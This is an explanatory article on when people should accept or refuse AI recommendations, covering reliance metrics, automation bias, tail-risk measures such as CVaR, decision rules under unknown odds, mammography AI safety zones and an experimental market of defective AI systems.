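# Human reliance on AI recommendations under downside risk and incomplete information

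## What a person decides when accepting or refusing an AI recommendation

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system proposes an action or a judgment and a person decides whether to act on it. Hospitals use it to read scans, armies to identify targets, and companies to sort network intrusion warnings. This keeps a human in control, and designers usually hope that the person and the system together will make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Research on how people treat such advice began in aviation and now covers medicine, criminal justice and war. Much of it is about whether people follow the advice too often or too rarely, which depends on what they stand to lose and how much they know about the system.

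A doctor sees a faint shadow on a chest scan and thinks it might be a tumour. The hospital's software marks the scan as normal. The software has done well in this hospital for a year and its maker reports high overall accuracy, but the doctor has no information about its accuracy on faint shadows.

A reviewer at a medical-device agency is assessing an application for a program that recommends which stroke patients to treat first. In the trial, the program's rankings were better on average than the doctors', but the application contains almost no information about the patients the program ranked wrongly.

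A security analyst opens an alert about an odd login, and an AI tool recommends closing it as harmless. The tool has recommended the same for hundreds of other alerts and, as far as anyone knows, has been right each time. One real intrusion among them could cost the company more than the tool has saved in labor.

Each of these people compares the recommendation with their own judgment, if they have one. The doctor has studied the scan, but the analyst, after a long shift, may not have formed a view. Each must also consider the losses that could follow from wrongly accepting or wrongly refusing the recommendation, which are rarely equal. A needless second scan takes a day and causes some worry, while a missed tumour may be fatal. Finally, each draws on what they know about the system, such as its track record, its testing and the kinds of case on which it fails. Refusing the recommendation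 means acting on human judgment, which can also be wrong. The doctor and the analyst can decide on each recommendation separately, but the regulator accepts or refuses them all in advance.

### Measuring reliance

When the doctor and the software agree, the doctor's final answer gives no clue as to whether the software had any influence. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance over disagreements only, a restriction that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also makes. Reliance is the probability that the person goes with the AI, given that the AI and the person's own answer differ:

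γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

Here a is the final decision, y_AI is the AI's recommendation, and y_H is the answer the person would give without it.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) tabulates a study in which 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions, first alone and then with an AI tool's answer shown. The doctors' own answers differed from the tool's in 2,572 of 10,580 judgments, and the doctors chose the tool's answer in 1,367 of those, a reliance level of 53%.

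Many studies would judge whether 53% was too much by looking at outcomes. They count over-reliance when a person follows a wrong recommendation and under-reliance when a person refuses a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used a version of this count. Under the usual version, a wrong final answer also counts as over-reliance when the person and the AI had made the same mistake separately. Applied to all the endoscopists' judgments, that version would give 1,666 cases of over-reliance: 1,126 shared mistakes and 540 disagreements in which a doctor gave up a right answer for the tool's wrong one. Yet the doctors ended up right in 1,781 of the disagreements, compared with 1,494 if they had ignored the tool.

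Counting outcomes means judging a decision by something the person could not know when making it. Guo and colleagues point out that this leads to a contradiction. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. Yet the outcome counts for the same experiments often show that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

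Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about whether each of ten patients has a tumour, so exactly one of them is right each time. The program is right about seven. If nothing on the scans hints at which seven, the doctor's best course is to follow the program in all ten cases. The three cases where the program is wrong are then counted as over-reliance. On average, a colleague who tries to be less trusting by refusing three of the ten recommendations at random will get fewer than six cases right but score better on over-reliance.

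Suppose the three patients the program gets wrong are the only ones with metal implants, which leave streaks across the scan. A doctor who notices the streaks can follow the program for the other seven patients, refuse it for these three, and get all ten right. The appropriate reliance level is then seven in ten. Guo and colleagues use this term for the reliance level of a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information. Over-reliance means a level above it, and under-reliance means a level below it.

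| What the doctor does | Reliance | Right answers | Lost through relying too much or too little | Lost through following in the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all ten recommendations | 10 of 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Follows seven, including all three implant cases | 7 of 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Follows four, none of them implant cases | 4 of 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The last two columns depend on the best score anyone could reach at the doctor's actual level of reliance. The *reliance loss* is ten minus that score. The *discrimination loss* is that score minus the doctor's real one, and it comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. (To compare experiments with different payoffs, Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the most that a perfect combination could add to the better of the doctor and the program working alone, which is three answers here.) The doctor who follows all ten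 recommendations and the doctor who follows the wrong seven each accept three wrong answers, but they need different help. A warning to trust the program less would not help the second doctor, who already relies on it at the right rate and needs to learn about implants.

This distinction changes how published results should be read. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the advice brought no improvement, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on the AI more than they should have, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Their main calculation treats the observed data as the true pattern, which overstates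 what a perfect decision-maker could achieve and so probably inflates the discrimination loss, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version. High reliance is also sometimes correct. In another of their reanalyses, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done better by following it every time.

The framework needs a human answer to compare with the AI's. People who see the recommendation first, as the security analyst does, may never form an answer of their own.

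### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. Aviation researchers first described it, and later work documented it in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

An early experiment shows how strongly people can rely on an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 students who worked through a simulated flight task, some of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The students with the aid knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. Six times the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and the students obeyed 3.92 of the six on average. Six other times it failed to announce an event, and the students with the aid missed 2.44 of these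 events on average, against 0.18 for the students without one. Yet the students with the aid underestimated the accuracy of its instructions, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Over the whole session, they still responded correctly more often than the students without the aid.

Anyone who knows the gauges are always right has no good reason to act against them, so these are errors by the decision standard as well as by the outcome count. Their cause is less clear, because some students may have read the gauges and discounted them, while others may never have looked. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can obscure such differences and lead to remedies, such as more training, that don't address every cause. In Skitka's second study, teaching students about the bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't reduce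 the number of events they missed. Adding a second crew member reduced neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra work.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants predicted how well business students had done, or how American states ranked by number of air passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would decide their bonus. The human forecasters' errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's on the first task and 90 to 97% larger on the second. Yet people who had seen the model forecast chose it less often than people who had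 not. In three of the four studies that made this comparison, the drop was clear even among those who had seen the model beat the human. Seeing the human's mistakes did not put people off the human in the same way.

Nobody in these experiments faced a rare disaster. In the first study, a forecast earned a dollar if it came within five percentiles of the truth and nothing otherwise, so a wild miss earned the same as a near miss. This makes the refusals hard to defend, but it also limits what we can learn from them about the doctor with the faint shadow, whose worry is a wild miss.

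One person can easily show both tendencies, sometimes one after the other. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* traces aversion partly to a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that a machine will make no mistakes. Someone who expects this has little reason to check early recommendations or to keep using the system after its first visible failure.

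The two can also occur together. The doctor who followed the program on the streaked scans and refused it on the clear ones showed both in the same ten cases, and medical students as a group did something similar in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*.

The labels "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" need care when they rest on outcomes alone. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 young members of the public to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. They coded following wrong AI advice as automation bias and rejecting right AI advice as algorithm aversion. But they randomized whether the advice was correct, and it was right about half the time, while the cadets had scored 77% during practice. At those rates, a cadet who refused the AI's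 advice at every disagreement would be right about three times in four, and the other refusals would be coded as algorithm aversion.

The cadets could not have known this. They had only a line about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the line described extensive testing and 4.6% of the time when it described testing still under way. The same line made almost no difference among the public.

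### Average losses, tail losses and unknown odds

Guo and colleagues score decisions by expected payoff, the average result over many decisions. An average can hide whether losses are frequent and small or rare and large. For example, one program might often send healthy patients for a needless second scan, while another rarely does so but occasionally misses a brain bleed. The second may have the better average even with the deaths included. Someone responsible for individual patients may reasonably give separate attention to tail losses, which are rare and much larger than usual. One way to measure them is conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in, for example, the worst 5% of cases.

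Tail losses are also slow to show up. Ordinary use soon reveals small, frequent errors, but a program with a rare fatal fault can have the same record as a program without one until the fault appears. The analyst may not notice a failure even after it happens, because an intrusion that the tool dismissed may be recorded as a success if nobody reopens closed alerts.

The other distinction is between known and unknown odds. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel knows the chance of losing, but someone betting on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag doesn't if the mix of colours is unknown. Decision theorists call this second situation ambiguity. The doctor's position would be closer to the roulette player's if the software's maker had published how often the software misses faint shadows. The doctor could then weigh that rate against the cost of another scan. With only an overall accuracy figure,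 the doctor has to guess the rate, and plausible guesses might range from negligible to alarming. When a miss could be disastrous, the doctor may decide based on the worst plausible rate and refuse good advice mainly for lack of information.

A person who refuses an AI recommendation still faces unknown odds. The doctor may not know how many faint shadows human readers have missed. If the agency turns down the stroke program, people will go back to ranking the patients themselves, and perhaps nobody has counted the rare failures of that method either.

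## When the better average is the worse choice

An imaginary hospital has to decide whether its doctors or an AI program should read a certain kind of scan. It scores every bad result on one scale of loss, from a wasted hour up to a death. The doctors lose 9 units on 99% of scans and 100 units on the other 1%, so their average loss is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 100 = 9.91 units a scan. The program loses only 6 units on an ordinary scan, but it has a fault that causes a loss of 1,000 units whenever a scan triggers it, and nobody knows the probability, p, of that happening.

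The program's average loss is 6 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × p, or 6 + 994p. This equals the doctors' 9.91 when p is about 0.39%, or one scan in 254. If the fault is rarer than that, the program has the better average.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose the hospital tests the program on 300 scans and the fault never appears. It would be a mistake to conclude that p is zero, and surgeons make the same mistake when they report a series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a simple correction called the rule of three. If an event hasn't occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

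The rule comes from asking how often a faulty program would pass. If each scan sets off the fault with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 clean tests is (1 − p)^300. At p = 0.1% this is 74%. At p = 0.39%, where the program is exactly as costly as the doctors, it is still 31%. At p = 1% it falls to about 5%, and the rule of three stops there. (The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, which gives p ≈ 3/n.)

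An upper limit of 1% means that a program with a higher p would have failed at least once in 95% or more of such test runs. It doesn't mean that p is probably near 1%. But the hospital can't rule out a p of 1%, at which the program's average loss would be 15.94, about 60% higher than the doctors'. The same clean record is also consistent with a program that is much better than the doctors. To bring the upper limit down to 0.39%, the hospital would need about 763 tests without a failure.

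All this assumes that the tests are independent and that the test scans resemble those the program will be used on. If one make of scanner causes the fault, testing 300 scans from another make won't reveal it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 300 scans were of children, the failure rate for children could be as high as 5%.

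### Measuring the tail

Suppose the hospital now somehow learns that p is 0.2%. The program's average loss is then 7.99, lower than the doctors' 9.91. But in a typical thousand scans, the doctors have ten losses of 100 units and the program has two of 1,000. A hospital that worries about its worst cases needs a way to compare these two patterns of loss.

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that the hospital can expect not to exceed with a chosen probability δ, such as 99%. With L for the loss on one scan:

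VaR_δ(L) = the smallest t for which Pr(L ≤ t) ≥ δ

The doctors' 99% VaR is 9, because they lose 9 units on exactly 99% of scans. The program's is 6 for any p up to 1%. The program is therefore better by VaR even at p = 1%, where its average is far worse. VaR doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the cut-off, so the program's VaR would still be 6 if the fault caused a loss of a million units.

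Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the losses in the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, defined it for investment portfolios as the average loss, given that the loss is at least as large as VaR. They assumed for simplicity that losses vary smoothly. The hospital's losses come in lumps, and there the definition breaks down: every loss the program makes is at least 6, so the "tail" would include all its scans. The definition in Besbes and Rieger (2026), *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, works for lumps as well:

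CVaR_δ(L) = 1/(1 − δ) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from δ to 1

This amounts to averaging exactly the worst 1% of scans, which gives 100 for the doctors. At p = 0.2%, failures make up a fifth of the program's worst 1% and ordinary scans fill the rest, so its CVaR is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 6 = 204.8.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a shortcut that doesn't require working out VaR first:

CVaR_δ(L) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − δ)

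For any p up to 1%, the program's minimum is at t = 6, which gives 6 + 994p/0.01, or 6 + 99,400p. The shortcut is most useful when there are many options, because a computer can search for the option and t together, often with standard linear programming.

| | Average loss | 99% VaR | CVaR (worst 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 9.91 | 9 | 100 |
| Program, p = 0.05% | 6.50 | 6 | 56 |
| Program, p = 0.2% | 7.99 | 6 | 205 |
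| Program, p = 0.39% | 9.88 | 6 | 394 |
| Program, p = 1% | 15.94 | 6 | 1,000 |

The program's CVaR equals the doctors' at p = 0.095%. When p is between 0.095% and 0.39%, the program has the better average but the worse tail. A hospital that wants to be confident about the worst 1% of scans needs about 3,170 clean tests, four times as many as it needs for the average. The choice of 1% is a judgment, and a smaller percentage requires more tests. Comparing the worst 5% would take about 2,800 tests, and the worst 0.1% about 31,700.

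### CVaR as a worst-case average

CVaR looks like a measure for people who know the odds and dislike large losses. It is also, exactly, a measure for people who distrust the odds. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, build on this second reading, which in symbols is:

CVaR_δ(L) = the maximum over w of E[w × L], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/(1 − δ) and E[w] = 1

Suppose an opponent can multiply the probability of each outcome by a weight w and wants to make the hospital's average loss as high as possible. With δ = 99%, no weight can exceed 100, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The opponent does best by giving the worst 1% of outcomes a weight of 100, which brings their total probability to 1 and leaves none for the other outcomes. The new average loss is therefore the average of the worst 1%.

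For the program at p = 0.2%, the opponent raises the chance of a failure from 0.2% to 20% and lowers the chance of an ordinary scan to 80%. The average loss becomes 204.8, the same figure as before. For the doctors, the opponent makes the 100-unit loss certain. A hospital that chooses by the worst 1% therefore makes the same choices as one that compares averages but fears that any outcome could be up to 100 times as likely as reported.

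Chow and colleagues extend this to a series of decisions. The opponent can change the odds at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any path cannot exceed 100, so things can go badly wrong at some steps but not at all of them.

This protection fails when the estimate of p is zero, because a hundred times zero is still zero. If the hospital enters the zero failure rate it saw in its 300 tests, the program's CVaR is 6 and the fault disappears from the calculation. CVaR guards against odds that are too low by some factor, so it only works with a sensible starting estimate of p.

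### Choosing with unknown odds

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example of ambiguity in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when the prize is for drawing red, and also when the same prize is for drawing black. No estimate of the mix in the second urn can justify both choices, because the first choice implies a belief that fewer than half of its balls are red, and the second implies a belief that fewer than half are black.

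In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule under which such choices are consistent. A person using their maxmin rule considers a whole set of probabilities, works out the average result of each option under every member of the set, and picks the option whose worst average is best. Someone who thinks the second urn could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls gives a bet on either colour a worst-case chance of 40%, and so prefers the known 50% both times. In terms of losses, the rule is:

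choose the option a with the smallest value of max over p in C of E_p[L(a)]

Here C is the set of probabilities the person takes seriously. Suppose the hospital takes seriously every p from zero to the rule-of-three limit. After 300 clean tests, the program's worst average is then 15.94 and the doctors' is 9.91, so the hospital keeps its doctors.

Leonid Hurwicz had suggested a less gloomy approach in 1951, which gives weight to the best case as well. With a weight α on the worst case, the program scores α × 15.94 + (1 − α) × 6. This is below 9.91 whenever α is less than about 0.39. A hospital that weighs the two cases equally would still refuse after 300 tests, but it would accept after about 380, where the maxmin rule requires 763. (Minimax regret, another rule for unknown odds, compares each option with whatever would have been best.)

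Under either rule, the answer depends on how much the hospital has been able to learn. Suppose the maker had run 3,500 clean tests but published only 300. The full record would put p below 0.086%, and the program would beat the doctors on both the average and the worst 1%. A hospital that used the maxmin rule and knew only about the published tests would still refuse the program. It would be applying its rule correctly, and the loss would result from the maker withholding the other 3,200 tests.

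### Whether the losses average out

If p is known and the failures are independent, rare losses largely even out over the thousands of scans a hospital reads, so the average is most of what matters. At p = 0.2%, the program would lose about 79,900 units over 10,000 scans and the doctors about 99,100. The difference is more than four standard deviations, so the program would almost certainly lose less. A hospital that can absorb twenty large losses has good reason to use the program, even though the program's CVaR on a single scan is twice the doctors'.

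But p is unknown, and it is the same for every scan. Reading more scans averages out chance differences between cases but doesn't lower p. If p is 1%, the total loss over 10,000 scans will be about 159,400 units, and the more scans there are, the more certain the hospital is to do worse than it would with its doctors.

Failures may also happen together, because every scan goes through the same program. Suppose the hospital reads 100 scans a day. With independent failures at p = 0.2%, more than two would occur on the same day about once in 900 days. Now suppose instead that on one day in 500, a change in the scanner's settings makes the program fail on every scan. The chance that any given scan fails is still 0.2% and the average loss is still 7.99, but the hospital loses 100,000 units on the bad day. Doctors also share training and habits, but they are less likely to all make the same mistake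 on the same day. If a faulty software update is the cause, the program could fail at the same time in every hospital that installs it.

Bank regulators changed their rules over a related problem. After trading losses in the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, replaced VaR with CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall. According to the committee's *The market risk framework in brief* (2019), two of the reasons were that VaR models measured tail risk poorly and that they allowed banks "unrestrained diversification benefits", meaning too much credit for the hope that gains in one place would offset losses in another. The change is a precedent for taking shared failures seriously, but it doesn't show how often AI programs fail together.

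VaR can mislead about combined risks even when the failures are independent. If p is 0.8%, the program's 99% VaR is 6 units for one scan but 1,006 for two, because the chance of at least one failure is then above 1%. By contrast, the CVaR of two scans together is never more than the sum of their separate CVaRs.

Besbes and Rieger add another source of tail risk, which is chance in the test results. Suppose p is 0.095%, so that the program and the doctors have the same CVaR of 100. Many hospitals each run 300 tests and adopt the program only if none fails. About three quarters adopt it and the rest keep their doctors. Neither choice is a mistake, since the CVaRs are equal, yet the worst 1% of scans across all the hospitals has an average loss of about 102. Only about a third of those scans lose 100 or 1,000 units. The rest are ordinary scans read by doctors, who lose 9 units on each, compared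 with 6 for the program. The added risk is tiny here, but in Besbes and Rieger's numerical examples, where the decision-maker picks whatever would have done best on past data, it accounts for roughly 74% to 97% of the shortfall against someone who knows the true odds.

### The doctors' own record

The comparison so far has unfairly favored the doctors, because it assumes the hospital knows their odds exactly. Suppose that doctors, too, could make a mistake that loses 1,000 units, and that a review of 300 of their past scans found none. By the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 1%. The doctors' worst average loss is then 19.81, compared with 15.94 for the program, so a hospital following the maxmin rule would now choose the program. It rejected the program earlier because the comparison allowed for unknown failures by the program but not by the doctors.

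Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, examined mammography data from three countries. In the Swedish data, a single radiologist called back 66% of the women who turned out to have breast cancer within two years, and 11% of those who did not. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible at the time. The radiologists' detection rate was 82% in women with the least dense breasts and 52% in those with the densest. A hospital that knew only the overall rate would know as little about how well its radiologists read dense breasts as the doctor with the faint shadow knows about the software.

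A program that clears some patients before a radiologist looks at them adds harm only when it clears a woman whose cancer the radiologist would have caught. Mastrianni and colleagues calculated the effect of having an AI clear the lowest-scoring half of the healthy women, along with any women with cancer who scored as low. In the Swedish data, detection fell by at most 0.2 percentage points in any breast-density group, while the share of healthy women correctly left alone rose from about 89% to 94%. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists in that data, and the two tended to agree about the women with cancer (correlation 0.67).

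In American data, where the AI was weaker than the radiologists and the correlation was 0.40, a similar cut-off reduced detection from 76% to 70%. Both calculations assume that radiologists would judge the remaining scans as before. Mastrianni and colleagues think this is unlikely, because radiologists adjust to how common cancer is among the women they see.

### When caution refuses everything

A hospital that cared only about the largest possible loss would compare 1,000 with 100 and keep its doctors. No number of clean tests would change that choice, because no finite test can show that p is exactly zero. CVaR approaches this worst-case rule as the tail shrinks from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% and beyond.

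The maxmin rule with a limit based on testing is less strict, since enough clean tests will satisfy it. But while the hospital waits for those tests, the doctors keep reading the scans, and if p is really 0.05%, the average loss per scan is 3.4 units higher than it would be with the program. Over 10,000 scans, the extra loss is about 34,000 units, equal to the loss from 34 of the failures the hospital is trying to avoid.

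Quigley, Revie and Dawson argue in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that the rule of three is the wrong number to use in such a comparison, because it compares a worst case for the new option with an ordinary estimate for the old one. Their example is a hospital where 2 of 500 feeding tubes had gone into the wrong place, a rate of 0.4%. The hospital introduced an extra X-ray check, and the next 125 tubes caused no known harm. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4%, so the hospital would need about 750 insertions without known harm to show an improvement. Quigley and colleagues propose the estimate 2/(5n), which gives 0.32%, and they conclude that the check reduced the risk.

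That conclusion is premature, because the hospital would still have had a 61% chance of 125 clean insertions if the check had done nothing. The formula gives a reasonable single estimate, but the sample is too small to show whether the check had an effect.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a more thorough argument for using a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three upper limit as the test's false-alarm rate puts the chance that she had the disorder below 2%. Using the paper's best estimate of that rate puts the chance at 5.3%. A higher false-alarm rate makes a positive result less likely to be correct, so using the cautious limit understates the danger to the child.

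They recommend a Bayesian calculation. The decision-maker starts with a range of beliefs about p, based on what is already known, updates them with the test results, and uses the mean of the updated beliefs to calculate the average loss on the next case. The starting beliefs matter a great deal when no failure has occurred. A common choice treats every p from 0 to 100% as equally likely, but this implies a 50% chance that the program fails on more than half of all scans, which is implausible.

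After 300 clean tests, different estimates give the hospital different answers:

| Estimate of p | Value | Program's average loss | Program's worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-of-three limit | 1% | 15.94 | 1,000 |
| Bayesian mean, with every p equally likely at first | 0.33% | 9.29 | 335 |
| Quigley and colleagues' formula | 0.13% | 7.33 | 139 |
| Bayesian mean, with prior evidence worth one failure in 2,000 scans | 0.04% | 6.43 | 49 |

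The doctors' figures are 9.91 and 100. Under both middle estimates, the program has the better average and the worse tail, so a hospital concerned about rare disasters can reasonably refuse it without assuming the worst about p. The last row shows that if the maker supplied a credible record of failures in similar programs, the same 300 tests would be enough to favour the program on both measures.

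Regulatory guidance sometimes requires the most cautious estimate. When a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials turns up after launch, the guidance has companies estimate its frequency using the rule of three and the size of the trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The review warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

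### Two mammography programs

A choice between two commercial AI programs for detecting breast cancer shows a similar conflict between overall performance and safety in the worst cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared both programs. In *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran them on 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 with biopsy-confirmed cancer and 600 that long-term follow-up had shown to be benign. Each program scores mammograms from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that cancer is more likely.

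The usual overall measure of such a program is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case. The first program had an AUC of 0.928 and the second 0.882, so a hospital choosing by AUC would buy the first.

Kim and colleagues asked instead how many cases each program could safely handle without a radiologist. In their method, which they call the Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic (SA-ROC), the hospital sets two targets. One is the share of cases called cancer that must really be cancer. The other is the share of cases called clear that must really be clear. The method then tries every score in the data as a possible cut-off:

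- The rule-out safe zone runs from the lowest score up to the highest cut-off at which the cases below it still meet the target for clear calls.
- The rule-in safe zone runs from the highest score down to the lowest cut-off at which the cases above it still meet the target for cancer calls.
- The "gray zone" is everything in between, and radiologists must read those cases.

This method assigns each patient to one of three actions, whereas a prediction set would give the radiologist a list of possible answers. To measure how much work remains, Kim and colleagues multiply the share of benign cases that the program can't clear by the share of cancers it can't confirm. Two simulated programs with the same AUC of 0.960 scored 0.709 and 0.344 on this measure at the strictest target, where the safe zones may contain no errors. The program with the lower score left much less for humans to do because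 its scores for healthy and sick patients overlapped less at the extremes.

The ranking of the real programs reversed at that target. The first program, which had the higher AUC, could clear 167 of the 1,000 mammograms without clearing a cancer, while the second could clear 290. The difference was 123 mammograms (95% confidence interval, 87 to 150). At targets below 95%, the first program was more efficient, so neither was safer for every purpose.

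Each cancer is involved in only 1 in 400 of the comparisons between cancers and benign cases that determine the AUC, so moving one cancer's score from the very top to the very bottom would lower the AUC by at most 0.0025. But at the strictest target, 100%, the lowest-scoring cancer alone sets the rule-out cut-off. If the program gives one cancer a very low score, every benign case with a higher score has to go to a radiologist.

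This also makes the result fragile. Kim and colleagues warn that cut-offs near the 100% target rest on very few cases. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, up to 0.75% of cancers in the wider population could still score below a cut-off set by the lowest of 400. If the program screened 100,000 women and 500 had cancer, it might wrongly clear about four of those cancers. A radiologist with the Swedish detection rate would miss about 170. The program's possible misses would add few to that number, but only if the new women and scanners resemble those in the study.

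Less strict targets have a different weakness, because a program can meet them and still miss every cancer when the disease is rare. Cancer was present in 40% of the study's mammograms, but it is far rarer in ordinary screening. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that cleared everyone would be right 99.5% of the time, enough to meet a 99% target for clear calls. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their zones depend on how common the disease is, and they simulated rates from 1% to 40%. A hospital would still have to set its target for its own patients, and check how many cancers the program misses as well as how often its clear calls are right.

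The radiologists who first read these mammograms were least accurate in the rule-out zone, where they flagged many benign cases as suspicious. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because at the strictest target that zone contains no cancers, so a false alarm is the only mistake a radiologist can make there. Still, each false alarm could lead to a needless recall.

Kim and colleagues also let a hospital assign a value to every outcome, including sending a case to a radiologist, and search for the cut-offs with the highest total value. When they set the values so that missing a cancer was unacceptable, the best policy for the first program was to clear nobody and leave all but the surest cancer cases to radiologists. The same program had been able to clear 167 mammograms in the same data without missing any cancers.

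## An experimental market for AI systems with hidden defects

A hospital that doubts an AI program can test it on old scans, as Kim and colleagues did with two mammography programs. Many users can't run such tests and must choose among products using only the figures published by the makers, who know far more about the defects. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, built a small market of this kind to study how people choose and how much a published accuracy score helps them.

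### Ten systems, some of them defective

In the experiment, 330 adults recruited online each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a photograph of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision alone or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

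Good systems gave the right answer 90% of the time and defective ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were defective, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. After every decision, a new pool with the same proportion of defective systems replaced the old one, so participants could not find a good system and keep using it. Participants who delegated had to accept the system's answer without seeing it, which is closer to the regulator's position than to reliance as defined earlier.

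Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy score, which was roughly 65% or 90%. A final group of 30, who faced nine defective systems, saw the accuracy score and a rating of each system's training data.

Every good system had a high accuracy score and good data. Every defective system had poor data, but a third of them also had a high accuracy score. The researchers included these because real test scores can mislead in the same way. A program trained on scans from one hospital may do well on test scans from that hospital and badly everywhere else.

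### What the accuracy score is worth

A low score always meant a defective system. A high score left some doubt, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. If d is the share of systems that are defective:

Pr(good | high score) = (1 − d) / ((1 − d) + d/3)

With six defective systems out of ten, four good systems and two defective ones have high scores, so the probability that a high-scoring system is good is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. Someone who picks one of these six gets the right answer 65% of the time (two thirds of 90% plus one third of 15%), compared with 45% for someone who picks blindly from all ten.

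Earlier studies of these tasks had found that people working alone are right 50 to 60% of the time, and Erlei and colleagues assumed 55%. With six defective systems, the score therefore makes delegation a good choice when it would otherwise be a mistake. With nine, the score barely helps, because only one of the four systems with high scores is good.

| Defective systems | Right answers, picking blindly | Right answers, picking a high score | Best course for someone right 55% of the time | Decisions delegated |
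|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | Always delegate | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | Delegate only if scores are shown | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | Never delegate | 33% |

The last column combines the participants who saw scores with those who saw only names. (The expected payoffs that Erlei and colleagues print for three and nine defective systems differ slightly from what these percentages imply, but they favour the same choices.)

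### Too little delegation and too much

Participants delegated less when more systems were defective, but the change was much too small. When three were defective, most participants should have delegated their decisions, but they kept about 40% of them. When nine were defective, they still delegated a third of their decisions to a market that was usually wrong.

Both errors were costly. Among participants who saw scores and were equally accurate on their own, delegating all ten decisions in a task rather than none was associated with earning about 116 more coins when three systems were defective and about 79 fewer when nine were. The most anyone could earn in a task was 300 coins.

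Experience should have helped participants judge the market more than it did. Someone who delegated ten decisions blindly would get about seven right in the best market and about two in the worst, a difference that is easy to notice. Yet when asked how many of the ten systems were defective, participants guessed too high when the answer was three and too low when it was six or nine, and their guesses barely improved. People who are unsure and answer near the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern. Participants may therefore have both under-used and over-used the systems because they responded too weakly to how many were defective. They also learned nothing about the systems on turns when they answered alone.

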